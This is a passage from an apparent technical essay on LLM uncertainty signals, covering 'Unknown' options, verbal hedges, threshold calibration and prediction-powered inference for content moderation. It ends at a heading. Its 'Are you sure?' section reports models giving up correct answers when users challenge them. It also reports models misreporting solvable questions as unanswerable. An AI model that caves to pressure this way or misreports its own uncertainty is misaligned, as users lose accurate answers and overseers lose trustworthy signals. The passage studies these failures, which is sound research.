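The researchers also added "Unknown" as a fifth option to 2,000 four-option questions on science, medicine, general knowledge and logic. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, and no model chose "Unknown" more than 7.4% of the time on any set. GPT-5.4-nano's flag rate had little to do with its ability. It got 50.6% right on LogiQA, a set of four-option logic questions, and chose "Unknown" for 5.6%, but on FOLIO it got 84.2% right and chose "Uncertain" for 22.2%. A platform that compared the two flag rates would have concluded that FOLIO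 was harder for the model.

The third experiment replaced "True", "False" and "Unknown" with the letters A, B and C to test whether the format of the labels explained the difference. The flag rate changed by at most 6.3 points. The fourth replaced the word "Unknown". "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" made no significant difference, and the random words "Triangular" and "Cerulean" were chosen nearly as often, within 6.2 points of the original rate. One response gave the reason for its choice as using "'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty".

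Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option triggers the abstention, whatever the option says, but their published prompts don't fully support this. When they added the third option to the true/false questions, they also changed the instruction from asking whether the hypothesis was "true or false" to asking whether it was "true, false, or undetermined". The random-word prompts kept the new instruction, so a model could easily infer that a third option such as "Cerulean" meant "undetermined". The four-option questions gained an option but no such instruction, which may partly explain why their results barely changed. A cleaner test would keep the original instruction and add only the random word.

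### Forced answers and the models' explanations

In the fifth experiment, the researchers repeated the questions that models had answered "Unknown", this time without that option. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 52.5% for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, to 83.4%.

The paper turns this into an estimate of how many flagged questions the models could really solve. Suppose that a model either knows the answer or guesses between two options, and let α be the share it knows. Then

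P(correct) = α + (1 − α) / 2, so α = 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32

By this estimate, about a third of the flags were on questions the models could answer. However, the error rate was higher among flagged questions (34%) than among all questions with two options (21%).

The researchers got these answers by continuing the same conversation, telling the model to pay more attention and avoid mistakes, and adding that the question "can be reasoned out based on objective factors". The model was therefore told that the question had an answer and given another attempt at it, so these are not quite forced answers. Some of the 66% may come from this extra help.

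In the sixth experiment, Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had chosen "Unknown" because the question was too difficult for them or because it was objectively unanswerable. For each model and question set, the models answered that the question was unanswerable in 94.6% to 100% of cases. The researchers interpret this as a gap between what the models can do and what they report about themselves.

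A simpler explanation is that the models made a logical error and then repeated it. The prompt describes the third outcome as "undetermined given the facts", which is a claim about the puzzle rather than the solver. A model that looks for a proof, fails to find one and concludes that none exists will naturally call the question unanswerable. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.4-nano completes a five-step proof when it has two options. When "Unknown" is also available, it checks a few of the facts, finds none that states the premise it needs, and stops. The extra option seems to have changed how far the model searched, as the sceptical view predicts, but the resulting "Unknown" is a wrong answer about the puzzle rather than an admission of doubt.

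The same ambiguity affects moderation. Both "uncertain" answers in Bachar and colleagues' system describe a fault in the evidence or the rule, not how hard the post was for the model to classify. A model can be wrong about these faults, just as it can be wrong about "yes" and "no".

### Reasoning, layers and training

If the "Unknown" option only changes the last step, the model's written reasoning should still point to the right answer. The seventh experiment tested this with DeBERTa, a smaller language model trained to judge whether one text supports or contradicts another. DeBERTa failed to infer the right label from 34.4% of the reasoning texts written without the option and from 37.0% of those written with it. Final-answer accuracy fell much more, from 79.4% without the option to 59.5% with it.

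The evidence that the reasoning survived is much weaker for the flagged questions, where DeBERTa got the right label from 40.6% of the texts and the opposite label from 37.4%. That split could easily arise by chance. The researchers accept in an appendix that this experiment alone doesn't establish that the right answer survived. The manual checks are also open to question. In one published example, the model's reasoning is that the premises do not force Jack to be an iPhone, and the researchers count this as having reached the correct answer, "False". But showing that premises don't prove a claim does not disprove it, so the answer that follows from the model's reasoning is "Uncertain".

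The eighth experiment used the logit lens on Olmo-3-7B, a small open model. This method estimates what the model would output if its computation stopped at a given layer. Adding the third option raised the log-odds of "UNKNOWN" against the other two labels, but sharply only in the last 8 of 33 layers. By the final layer the increase was 11.7 in the version trained on example instructions and responses, 5.4 in the base model, and 0.6 in a version trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone.

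Some increase is unsurprising, because only one prompt includes the word "UNKNOWN". The differences between the versions are more informative and suggest that training on example responses strengthens the effect. Ling and colleagues also claim that the middle layers preserve the correct answer, but they acknowledge that they inferred this rather than reading "True" or "False" directly from those layers.

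Their explanation is that instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, rewards the same "I can't answer" response both when a question has no answer and when the model failed to find one that exists. A model trained on both cases may learn that the third option is acceptable whenever a question takes some work. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't examine any of the models' training data.

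The ninth experiment produced evidence for both sides. When the researchers asked the flagged questions three more times, the models answered "Unknown" all three times for 66.1% of them, so the flags were not just random variation. The researchers then used 600 questions for which "Unknown" was the correct label. The models chose it for 85.1% of these, compared with 34.5% of the answerable ones. Used as a yes-or-no signal of whether a question is answerable, the label has an AUROC of about 0.75. Models that picked "Unknown" merely because it was offered could not produce such a gap.

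The last experiment varied other conditions:

- *Difficulty.* On FLD, the flag rate rose with the number of steps in the proof (a rank correlation of 0.32). But it could exceed 20% even on puzzles that take one to three steps.
- *Randomness and order.* Raising the temperature, which makes the output more random, increased the flag rate by at most 7.4 points. Moving "Unknown" to another place in the list changed it by at most 4.1 points.
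- *Training and size.* The researchers compared four sizes of Gemma 4, each with and without instruction tuning. At the two smaller sizes, tuning added between 0.8 and 1.5 points of wrong "Unknown" answers on FLD for every point of accuracy it gained. At the two larger sizes, the accuracy gain remained and the gap in flag rates largely closed.

The last result is good news for users of larger models, because the tuned models, which are the ones people use, flagged fewer answerable questions as they grew. But the gap closed partly because the untuned models gave more "Unknown" answers at larger sizes, so size did not simply remove the behaviour.

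The size of the effect in a current moderation system is hard to estimate. Ling and colleagues report that a partner company hosted the commercial models they tested, and that these performed very differently from the public versions. They did not test a commercial flagship, which the Gemma results suggest would be less affected. The moderation model in Bachar and colleagues' study rarely chose either "uncertain" option, so offering one doesn't always lead to heavy use.

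### "Inconclusive" and "Not Enough Evidence"

In text classification, an "uncertain" result can also come from the software around the model. Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (*FLARE*, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, to sort 900 election-related texts into six kinds of manipulation, such as "Conspiracy" and "Trolling". They ran each text six times under each of three prompts. They counted a text as "Inconclusive" if none of the six runs produced a valid label in the required format.

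A prompt with short definitions of the categories left 13 texts inconclusive (1.4%). On the same texts, a prompt that added two labelled examples per category left 476 inconclusive (52.9%), so the difference came entirely from the prompt. In 337 of the 476 cases, the program could not parse the model's answers, for instance because the model wrote "Classification: Conspiracy" instead of the category name followed by an explanation. A third prompt, with one worked example per category and fuller instructions, left only 44 texts inconclusive (4.9%), so adding examples does not always cause the problem.

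Some of these "parsing errors" look like sensible answers to a badly designed question, because none of the six categories was for text without manipulation. Given a post about Tennessee leading the country in innovation, the model answered "None" and "Not Applicable" and added that the text contained no manipulation. Under the second prompt, a platform that sent every inconclusive text to its reviewers would have sent them more than half of the collection, mostly because of formatting or a missing category. Making the model answer with a single digit, as Bachar and colleagues did, should prevent most of the formatting failures, but it would not add the missing category.

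Fact-checking systems often include a verdict of "Not Enough Evidence". Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, compared two ways of producing verdicts on 500 claims. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, relied only on what it remembered from training, it gave this verdict to 235 claims (47%). A pipeline that first retrieved documents gave it to 12 (2.4%). Only 8 claims received this verdict from both methods.

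Bakke and Heggelund describe the first pattern as a cautious bias, but "uncertain" may also have been an accurate answer, because the prompt contained no evidence. When the model answered "Refuted" from memory, the pipeline agreed 81% of the time, which suggests that the model was reasonably selective about when it gave a definite verdict. This example gives the sceptical view limited support. The verdict depended heavily on what was in the prompt, as it should, but a user who read it as a property of the claim would have been wrong about nearly half of the collection. Most of those claims could be checked once the system had relevant documents.

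### What models mean by "likely"

The ordinary phrases models use to express doubt also depend on the prompt. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) asked models short factual questions and used a small program, trained on human ratings, to convert phrases such as "I believe" into confidence scores. They compared plain questions with prompts that told the model to hedge when uncertain and prompts that asked for a numerical confidence. The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers on SimpleQA, with refusals counted as zero confidence.

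| Model | Plain question | Told to hedge | Asked for a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.616 | 0.818 | 0.492 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.545 | 0.714 | 0.640 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.759 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5 | 0.504 | 0.528 | 0.723 |

A user who asked Claude Sonnet 4 for its confidence as a number would have concluded that its confidence was useless, while one who asked for hedges would have found it quite informative. The reverse was true for GPT-5. These models are no longer the newest, but the comparison shows that relying on a single prompt can easily lead to the wrong conclusion about a model.

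Tao and colleagues take the improvement under the hedging prompt as a sign that the models have information about their own uncertainty but need an explicit request to express it. That seems right, and it limits the sceptical view. An instruction to hedge contains no information about which answers are wrong, so if the hedges fall mostly on wrong answers, that information must have come from the model. The prompt still determines whether and how the information appears, which is a problem for stability.

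Even when hedges are informative, they may not mean what a reader expects. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected published ratings of how people interpret 115 phrases, then used GPT-4o's right and wrong answers to estimate what the same phrases should mean when the model uses them. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rate "very likely" at 0.853, but the fitted value for GPT-4o on a set of science questions was 0.355. For "almost certain", the values for people and GPT-4o were 0.92 and 0.677 respectively. GPT-4o's value for "I think" was 0.710, so by this measure it was a better sign of a right answer than "almost certain".

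The order of the phrases is probably more reliable than the numbers. The reported values for GPT-4o run from exactly 0 ("likely") to 1 ("absolutely certain"), and all are multiples of 1/31 to within rounding, which suggests that the researchers rescaled them to fill the range. If so, the 0 means that "likely" ranked lowest in the list, not that every answer containing it was false.

Still, when Duan and colleagues used the human ratings to score the models' phrases, the scores separated right from wrong answers better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with an AUROC of 0.41. A person who trusted its more confident phrases there would have done worse than one who ignored them. Using values fitted to the model's own answers instead raised the AUROC to about 0.6.

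### "Are you sure?"

The same argument applies to the second pass. If asking about certainty produces doubt by itself, a changed answer is weak evidence that the first one was wrong. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested this on classification with the FlipFlop experiment. A model labelled an item, a simulated user challenged the label, and the model confirmed or changed it. If the reply was unclear, the user asked for a final answer. The researchers ran 67,640 conversations with ten models, seven tasks and five challenges, excluding tasks on which a model's initial accuracy was close to random guessing.

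When challenged, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17%. All ten models lost accuracy overall, from 1.3 points for Cohere's Command-XL to 35.1 for Claude 1.3. Some challenges went beyond asking the model to reconsider and added a claim, such as that a teacher had called the answer wrong. Asking only "Are you sure?" changed 27% of the answers and lowered accuracy by 8 points, and adding "I don't think so" before it more than doubled both figures.

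Every model changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones, so the changes were not random. GPT-4, the most accurate of the ten, changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. But because 88.4% of its initial answers were right, it changed right answers to wrong ones on about 9% of all items and could have corrected at most about 3.5%. A model can have some information about its errors and still lose accuracy when asked to reconsider every answer.

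The direction of the changes also varied between models. On a task about whether arguments were valid, 77% of GPT-4's changes went from "valid" to "invalid", compared with 6% of Claude 1.3's. Part of this difference may reflect which label each model had chosen more often at first, but the difference is still hard to explain if both models were simply finding their mistakes.

Laban and colleagues suspected that training data contain few challenges to correct answers, so models learn to give way whenever a user objects. They trained Mistral-7B on artificial conversations in which the first answer was right half of the time. The best version cut the average loss of accuracy from 9.5 to 3.8 points, but the loss was still about 13 points on the hardest tasks and challenges, which the researchers had kept out of the training. The training reduced apologies much more than it reduced giving way,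 with apologies falling from 61% of conversations to almost none.

Laban and colleagues found a common weakness in these ten models, all now obsolete, but more recent work finds large differences between models. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, repeated the test on four newer models with 200 reasoning and mathematics questions, challenging answers with "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!" Some models gave up correct answers under pressure and others strongly resisted, and their accuracy on the first attempt did not explain the difference. *Who Flips?* (2026) reports the same for seven frontier models that faced written counterarguments. Models changed their answers more often when the prompt attributed the counterargument to the model itself. In methods where a model criticises its own work, attributing the criticism to the model can therefore affect the outcome independently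 of the criticism's content.

Neither result shows how many answers would have changed without a challenge. To measure this, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, compared each challenged conversation with the same conversation without the challenging line, in about 760,000 replays across eleven frontier models. The challenges' effects were several times larger on items where the model was already close to switching. That favours the view that doubt exists before anyone asks, because a challenge that created doubt from nothing would affect all items about equally. But in the most affected cases, about half of the total effect still came from items on which the model had been certain.

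Huang and Zhang also found that models that withstood a flat contradiction did not necessarily withstand a challenge that named no alternative, and vice versa. On questions with a correct answer, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without writing out any reasoning. A simple count of changed answers would not distinguish between these two behaviors.

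With yes/no answers, the challenges shifted the models towards "no", which for the referee post means that it doesn't break the rule. A platform that asked "Are you sure?" about every verdict might therefore remove fewer posts simply because the question raised the decision threshold, the amount of evidence the classifier needs before it answers "yes". False alarms would fall and missed threats would rise, even if the model had no new information about any post.

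## The view that only a threshold fitted to labelled data can be trusted

A platform can use a model's confidence without knowing whether it reflects real doubt or the wording of the prompt. It can run the classifier on posts that people have already labelled and count the errors at each level of confidence. If the classifier mislabels 5 of the 100 posts with a stated confidence of 0.90 or more, the platform can expect an error rate of roughly 5% in that range from this model, with this prompt, on similar posts.

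On this view, the confidence signal only has to provide separation, which means ranking riskier items below safer ones more often than not, because the labelled examples supply the error rate. A model that states 0.99 for most of its right answers and 0.97 for most of its wrong ones is badly calibrated, but a cut-off of 0.98 still separates most of the right answers from most of the wrong ones.

### From labelled posts to a threshold

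Suppose the platform wants no more than 11% of the labels it releases to be wrong. It draws 200 posts at random from its ordinary traffic, has experts label them, and records the classifier's label and confidence for each. For every threshold it is considering, it counts how many of the classifier's labels it would release and how many of those are wrong.

The raw error rate is not safe to use directly, because the sample may have been lucky. The Clopper–Pearson method instead finds the highest error rate that the sample does not rule out. With w errors among m answered posts, this upper limit is the rate R that solves

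P(Binomial(m, R) ≤ w) = δ

The platform accepts a 5% chance, δ, of drawing a misleading sample. For 5 errors in 100 answers, R is 10.2%. If the true error rate were higher than 10.2%, a sample of 100 answers would contain 5 or fewer errors less than 5% of the time.

| Confidence threshold | Posts answered (of 200) | Errors | Raw error rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
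| 0.90 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 10.2% |
| 0.80 | 150 | 12 | 8.0% | 12.6% |

All three raw rates are below 11%, but the upper limit at 0.80 is not. The platform therefore sets the threshold at 0.90. It releases the labels of new posts that reach this score and sends the rest, about half of all posts, to people.

Stricter targets need more labels. Even if the classifier makes no errors, it must answer 59 labelled posts before the upper limit falls below 5%, and 299 before it falls below 1%.

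### Trying several thresholds on the same sample

The limit of 10.2% is valid for a single threshold chosen in advance. Our platform tested three and kept the one it preferred, which makes it more likely that the chosen threshold passed by chance. Suppose it had tried 20 thresholds, each with a true error rate just above the target. Each would have up to a 5% chance of passing, so if the results were independent, there would be up to a 64% chance that at least one passed. Thresholds tested on one sample share many of their posts, so the actual chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

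The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds. With three thresholds, the upper limit at 0.90 rises from 10.2% to 11.9%, which exceeds the target. The platform would then have to use a threshold of 0.95, at which the classifier answers only 30% of posts.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, reduced this cost by testing fewer thresholds. Their algorithm sorts the m labelled items by confidence and runs a binary search, moving to a looser threshold after a pass and a stricter one after a failure. It therefore needs only about log₂ m tests, and it divides δ by that number. The guarantee is that

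P(selective risk > r*) < δ

where r* is the target error rate and the probability is over the random draw of the labelled sample. Geifman and El-Yaniv make no assumption about the quality of the confidence score. A bad score leaves the guarantee intact, but the classifier may then answer very little, or the algorithm may return a limit far from the target.

They tested the method on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, they used about 5,000 labelled images to choose the threshold and another 5,000 to check it, with δ at 0.001. With a target error rate of 2%, the classifier answered 85% of the test images and got 1.5% of those wrong. With a target of 1%, it answered 79% and got 0.9% of those wrong. Without a threshold, the network was already right about 94% of the time, so there were few errors to remove. LLM classifiers applying contested policies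 usually make far more errors.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ. The platform lists its thresholds before looking at the labels, tests them from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure. In the example, 0.95 and 0.90 pass and 0.80 fails, so the platform keeps 0.90. The procedure goes wrong only if it accepts a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target. The first such threshold on the list has at most a 5% chance of passing, and if it fails, the platform never tests the ones after it.

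### LLM judges and their agreement with people

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) applied fixed-sequence testing to LLM judges that predict which of two texts people would prefer. The judge gives a verdict only if its confidence reaches the threshold. The target was at least 90% agreement with people for summaries and at least 85% for chatbot answers. They fitted the threshold on 500 human labels with δ at 0.1, then repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. The table shows how often each method reached its target.

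| How the threshold was chosen | Coverage, summaries | Runs on target, summaries | Coverage, chatbot answers | Runs on target, chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the judge's confidence at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Loosest threshold that meets the target in the sample | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Fixed-sequence test | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The middle row is the most useful comparison because it also uses labelled data. A threshold that only just meets the target in the sample will miss it on new items about half the time. Adding the upper limit raised the success rate to the guaranteed 90% with little change in coverage. The comparison is imperfect because the first two rows use GPT-4 Turbo alone, while the last uses a sequence of three models in which low-confidence items go on to a stronger model.

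The quality of the signal still determines how much the judge can answer. When Jung and colleagues used the middle row's method to fit a threshold to Mistral-7B alone, the model covered 5.6% of the summaries and none of the chatbot answers. They also got a better signal than the judge's own probability by prompting the model five times, each time with a few examples of one annotator's preferences, and averaging the results. For GPT-4 Turbo on one set of chatbot answers, this raised AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723 and cut ECE from 0.217 to 0.095. These models are now old, but the statistical argument does not depend on the model.

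### COIN and the false discovery rate

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to question answering. The method counts the errors among calibration answers whose uncertainty is below a threshold, computes an upper limit on the true error rate, and selects the loosest threshold that keeps this limit below the target. Wang, Duan and colleagues call this control of the false discovery rate (FDR), by which they mean the error rate among the answers the system releases. Statisticians usually define the FDR as an average over repeated samples. COIN gives a stronger guarantee, of the same kind as Geifman and El-Yaniv's, that with probability 1 − δ the chosen threshold has an error rate below the target.

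COIN needs no Bonferroni correction because it accepts a threshold only if every stricter one also passes, which is the stopping rule of fixed-sequence testing. Wang and colleagues argue instead that the correction is unnecessary because the error rate usually rises as the threshold loosens. If the error rate doesn't rise steadily, COIN may stop too soon and lose coverage, but its error guarantee still holds.

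They tested COIN on five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using half of the data for calibration and setting δ to 0.05. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set, COIN kept 85% of Qwen2.5-14B's correct answers at a target error rate of 15%, 36 percentage points more than an earlier method, conformal alignment. At a target of 19% it kept all of them, but the model's error rate without any filter appears to have been about 16.5%, so meeting that target required no filtering.

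The researchers also tried Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler formula that gives a looser limit: 17.2% for 5 errors in 100 answers, compared with 10.2% for the exact method. They report that it often kept more correct answers on CommonsenseQA, for example 92% compared with 79% for Vicuna-13B. This is probably an effect of the scoring, because a looser limit can only make the threshold stricter and so cannot release more answers. The scoring set the share of correct answers kept to zero in any trial where the test error exceeded the target, which happens more often with the exact method because its error rate is closer to the target.

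A threshold outside the model also stays adjustable, while training a model to say "I don't know" tends to fix how often it answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared the two approaches on three open models and three sets of factual questions. When the methods answered the same share of questions, 84.3% of the answers withheld by a model trained to abstain would have been wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a threshold on how much the meaning of repeated answers varied, but only 59.5% for a threshold on the model's raw token probabilities. The trained model gave better answers, but Zhang and colleagues reproduced that improvement by training for accuracy and leaving abstention to a threshold.

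### Correcting the scores

A threshold guarantees an average risk over all the answers released, but doesn't measure the risk of each one. A platform that treats a false accusation of terrorism as worse than a missed insult needs a probability for each post, so that it can apply Chow's rule with different penalties for different errors. It can also use labelled data to get these probabilities, by correcting the model's own.

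Both standard corrections adjust the log-odds of "yes", z = log(P(yes) / P(no)). Temperature scaling, which Hu used on moderation models, replaces the probability of "yes" with σ(z / T), where T is the temperature and σ converts log-odds to a probability.

Platt scaling uses σ(az + b), and temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that the extra term makes Platt scaling more flexible for yes/no questions. In both methods, the evaluator chooses the parameters that make the labels of a held-out sample most probable.

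Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.97, so z is 3.48. A temperature of 2 halves z to 1.74, which lowers the probability to 0.85. The same temperature moves a post at 0.60 to 0.55, and its label is still "yes". Platt scaling with a = 0.5 and b = −1 turns 0.97 into 0.68 and 0.60 into 0.31, so the second label changes to "no". The shift b moves the decision threshold, which is useful for a model that labels too many posts "yes". Unlike a temperature, it can also change which verdicts rank as most confident, because it lowers confidence in "yes" and raises it in "no".

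Hovsepian, Liu and Murugesan (2024), in *Label with Confidence*, measured how many labels such corrections need. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which they had trained to classify products, on 12 new yes/no tasks. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.070 before correction. With 100 labels from the task itself, the best of six combinations reduced the gap by 46%, to 0.038. A random sample with a separate scale and shift for each label did nearly as well, at 0.042.

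With only ten labels, every method made calibration worse, and average gaps ranged from 0.098 to 0.123. Labels from other product tasks barely helped, even when Hovsepian and colleagues chose similar tasks. These results support the claim that a platform needs enough labels for its own rule.

### A confident choice among wrong legal holdings

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested what models do when the right answer is missing. Each item in CaseHOLD, a dataset built from US court opinions, pairs a passage that cites a case with five candidate statements of what that case held. Demir added the option "none of these" and, in 1,670 of the 5,314 items, replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made "none of these" the right answer.

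In a pilot on 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna stated its confidence in each answer. When no holding was correct, it still picked one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models, the same type of system as Jev.

Withholding every answer with a confidence below 0.90 nevertheless cut the wrong picks to about the level that Demir achieved by letting a decision model veto them. The scores were misleading at face value but still useful for ranking answers. As Demir points out, though, finding such a threshold requires labelled data, and a lawyer without any might have thought 0.70 cautious enough. Demir does not report how many correct answers the 0.90 threshold withheld, so we can't judge from the pilot whether avoiding the wrong picks was worth losing those answers.

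The main study complicates the claim that only a fitted threshold can be trusted. One of its rules accepts an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a decision model called pplx-decider picks the same option. This rule needs no fitted threshold, and it cut the share of items with a wrong citation from 18.4% to 9.4%. However, it also raised the share of items sent to a person despite having a correct holding from 3.0% to 12.7%. Gemini's own use of "none" was also better than any threshold on the four decision models' probabilities. At the same 4.2% rate of needless abstention, Gemini recognised 62.2% of the items with no correct holding, while a threshold on pplx-decider's probabilities recognised 57.7%.

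Defenders of fitted thresholds can reply that Demir needed labels to discover this. A firm could adopt the agreement rule without labels, but it would not know whether its error rate was 9% or 30%. Labels cannot determine how cautious to be, however, because that depends on how bad a wrong citation is compared with a needless review. When the two were treated as equally bad, a decision model alone did nearly as well as any combination. When a wrong citation was treated as ten times as bad, the best rule for most pairs of models sent more than half of the items to a person. Demir knows of no estimate of the true ratio in legal research.

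### Correcting totals for a whole collection

Many users care less about single items than about an overall figure, such as the share of all posts that break a rule. A small expert-labelled sample can correct that figure for the LLM's mistakes, on average, without identifying each mistake.

High accuracy alone does not make such totals reliable. Suppose 10% of posts in each of two dialects break the rule, and the classifier catches them all. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the posts that follow the rule in one dialect and 12% in the other, it is about 94% accurate overall, but it reports violation rates of 12% and 21%, which would lead a researcher to report a difference that doesn't exist. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) reports that using LLM labels that were 80–90% accurate produced substantial bias and invalid confidence intervals.

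*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses the expert-labelled sample to measure how far prediction errors shift the estimate, and then removes that shift. For a simple average, the estimate has the two parts that *PERRY* (2025) describes:

θ̂ = (average LLM label over the N unlabelled items) + (average of expert label − LLM label over the n labelled items)

Suppose the LLM labels 19% of 100,000 posts "yes". Experts label a random 500 and say "yes" to 70 (14%), while the LLM says "yes" to 90 of the same posts (18%). The correction is −4 points, which lowers the estimate from 19% to 15%. If the LLM wrongly labelled 30 of the 500 posts "yes" and missed 10 violations, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 points. The expert labels alone would give 14% with a margin of 3.0 points, and experts would have to label roughly 270 more posts to reduce that margin to 2.5.

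*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions reduce efficiency but leave the result valid. In the basic version, they can make the margin of error wider than it would be without the LLM. This would have happened if the LLM had made 75 errors on the 500 posts instead of 40, giving a margin of about 3.3 points. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the LLM's labels by a number λ in both parts of the formula. The data determine where λ falls between 0, which ignores the LLM, and 1, which gives the original method.

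Design-based supervised learning, the method in *Using Imperfect Surrogates*, allows some documents a higher chance of expert labelling than others, provided the researcher sets and records each chance π. It then replaces each LLM label f with

Ỹ = f + (R / π) × (Y − f)

where Y is the expert label and R is 1 if an expert labelled the document and 0 if not. A document with a 1% chance of selection stands for 100 like it, so its correction counts 100 times. Researchers can use these corrected values in a regression, for example to compare dialects.

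In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) introduce confidence-driven inference, which uses the model's own doubt to choose texts for human labelling, focusing on those the LLM is likely to get wrong. Because the researcher controls the selection, weighting can correct for its effect on the average, and the confidence intervals remain valid even if the model's confidence scores are poor. On tasks about politeness, stance and bias, the method needed over 25% fewer human labels. It is perhaps the easiest way to reconcile this view with the case for acting on a model's doubt, because poor confidence scores waste money on labelling but don't invalidate the conclusion.

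The platform can't use any of these estimators to find which posts have the wrong label. It might estimate that 15% of posts break the rule, but the referee post would still be wrongly labelled "yes".

### Labels cost money, data change, and people make mistakes

The most obvious objection is that people adopt LLM classifiers to avoid paying for labels. But the studies by Hovsepian and by Jung used only 100 to 500 labels. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023), design-based supervised learning with only 25 expert labels produced intervals that contained the true value more than 86% of the time on each of 17 tasks. That is below the 95% researchers usually aim for, but good for so few labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing the number of labels in advance, and warns that treating predictions as expert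 labels leads to samples that are too small.

Labelling enough examples costs more when violations are rare. If 1% of posts contain threats, a random sample of 500 will contain about five, far too few to estimate how many threats the classifier misses. Each new rule also needs its own sample. Still, anyone who wants to know a classifier's error rate has to pay for labels, whether or not they use a threshold. The objection therefore applies mainly to platforms that would not otherwise measure their errors.

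Changes in the data are more damaging, because all these guarantees assume that new items come from the same source as the labelled ones. This assumption fails when a platform expands to a new country or users reword their posts to get past the filter. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier experiments in which both accuracy and calibration deteriorated when the data changed. Jung and colleagues fitted thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots, tested them on answers from another, and still met the target in more than 90% of runs. But both groups were answering the same kinds of user requests, so the change was mild compared with a new language.

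Changing to a new version of the model has a similar effect. When Zhang and colleagues trained models for accuracy, the models' own confidence signals often became weaker. A separate program that estimated confidence from the models' internal activations largely kept its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but only after the researchers refitted it.

The practical reply is to keep labelling a small random sample and repeat the test. The sample must include posts that the classifier answered. If experts see only the flagged posts, the platform will learn nothing about errors among the rest, such as the 300 unnoticed errors in the expansion example. The platform also has to keep this sample separate from the one used to improve the prompt. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* warns that reusing training data for the correction makes the errors look too small and the intervals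 too narrow.

Finally, a guarantee measured against human labels only limits disagreement with those labels. If a yes/no classifier is wrong on 3% of posts and the labels are independently wrong on 5%, the two will disagree on 7.7%, and the classifier will look worse than it is. Shared mistakes are more dangerous because they hide errors. If the experts and the model both miss a new slang term for a threat, the measured error rate will be too low, and a larger sample won't help. The problem is greater still when a program supplies the labels, as in COIN's tests on open questions, where an answer counted as correct if its text was similar enough to the reference.

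Having several labels per item at least shows where people disagree. In the chatbot experiment by Jung and colleagues, an average of 90% of annotators shared the majority view on the items the judge answered, and 82% on those it did not answer. Some of the unanswered items may have no clearly right label. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) extends the debiasing approach to expert labels that contain errors, but a platform whose experts disagree about what counts as a threat also has to decide whose judgement to measure errors against.

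## Do items marked "uncertain" contain more errors?

If a model's "uncertain" labels are informative, the answers it gives when forced to choose should be wrong more often on flagged items than on the rest. The two error rates should be about equal if the flag is only a response to the prompt. This comparison also matters for fitted thresholds, because a threshold only discards answers if the signal behind it doesn't rank items by their likelihood of error. Ordinary records rarely allow the comparison because they contain "uncertain" in place of the answer an evaluator would need.

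### The forced-answer test

The direct test takes two runs over the same labelled items:

1. Run the classifier with "uncertain" allowed, and record which items it flags.
2. Run it again on every item with "uncertain" removed and the rest of the prompt unchanged.
3. Compare the forced error rate of the flagged items with that of the unflagged ones.

The second run has to start a new conversation. If the evaluator instead replies to each flag with "you must choose", the model can use its earlier reasoning, so the result measures a second attempt at the item. The second run also has to include the unflagged items, because their answers may change when the "uncertain" option is removed.

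Selective accuracy, the accuracy on unflagged items, can't show whether flagged items contain more errors. A classifier that flags 20% of posts and gets 87.5% of the rest right could have the informative flag from the thousand-post example, or it could be right on 87.5% of all posts and flag at random.

Zong and colleagues' I-CALM experiment came close to a proper test because the model had to give its best guess whenever it abstained. GPT-5 mini's guesses on those questions were clearly wrong more often than its other answers. But the questions were open factual ones, where a guess is nearly always wrong. With two labels, a guess is right half the time, so the same lack of knowledge produces a much lower error rate when the model is forced to answer.

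### Applying the test to the "Unknown" experiments

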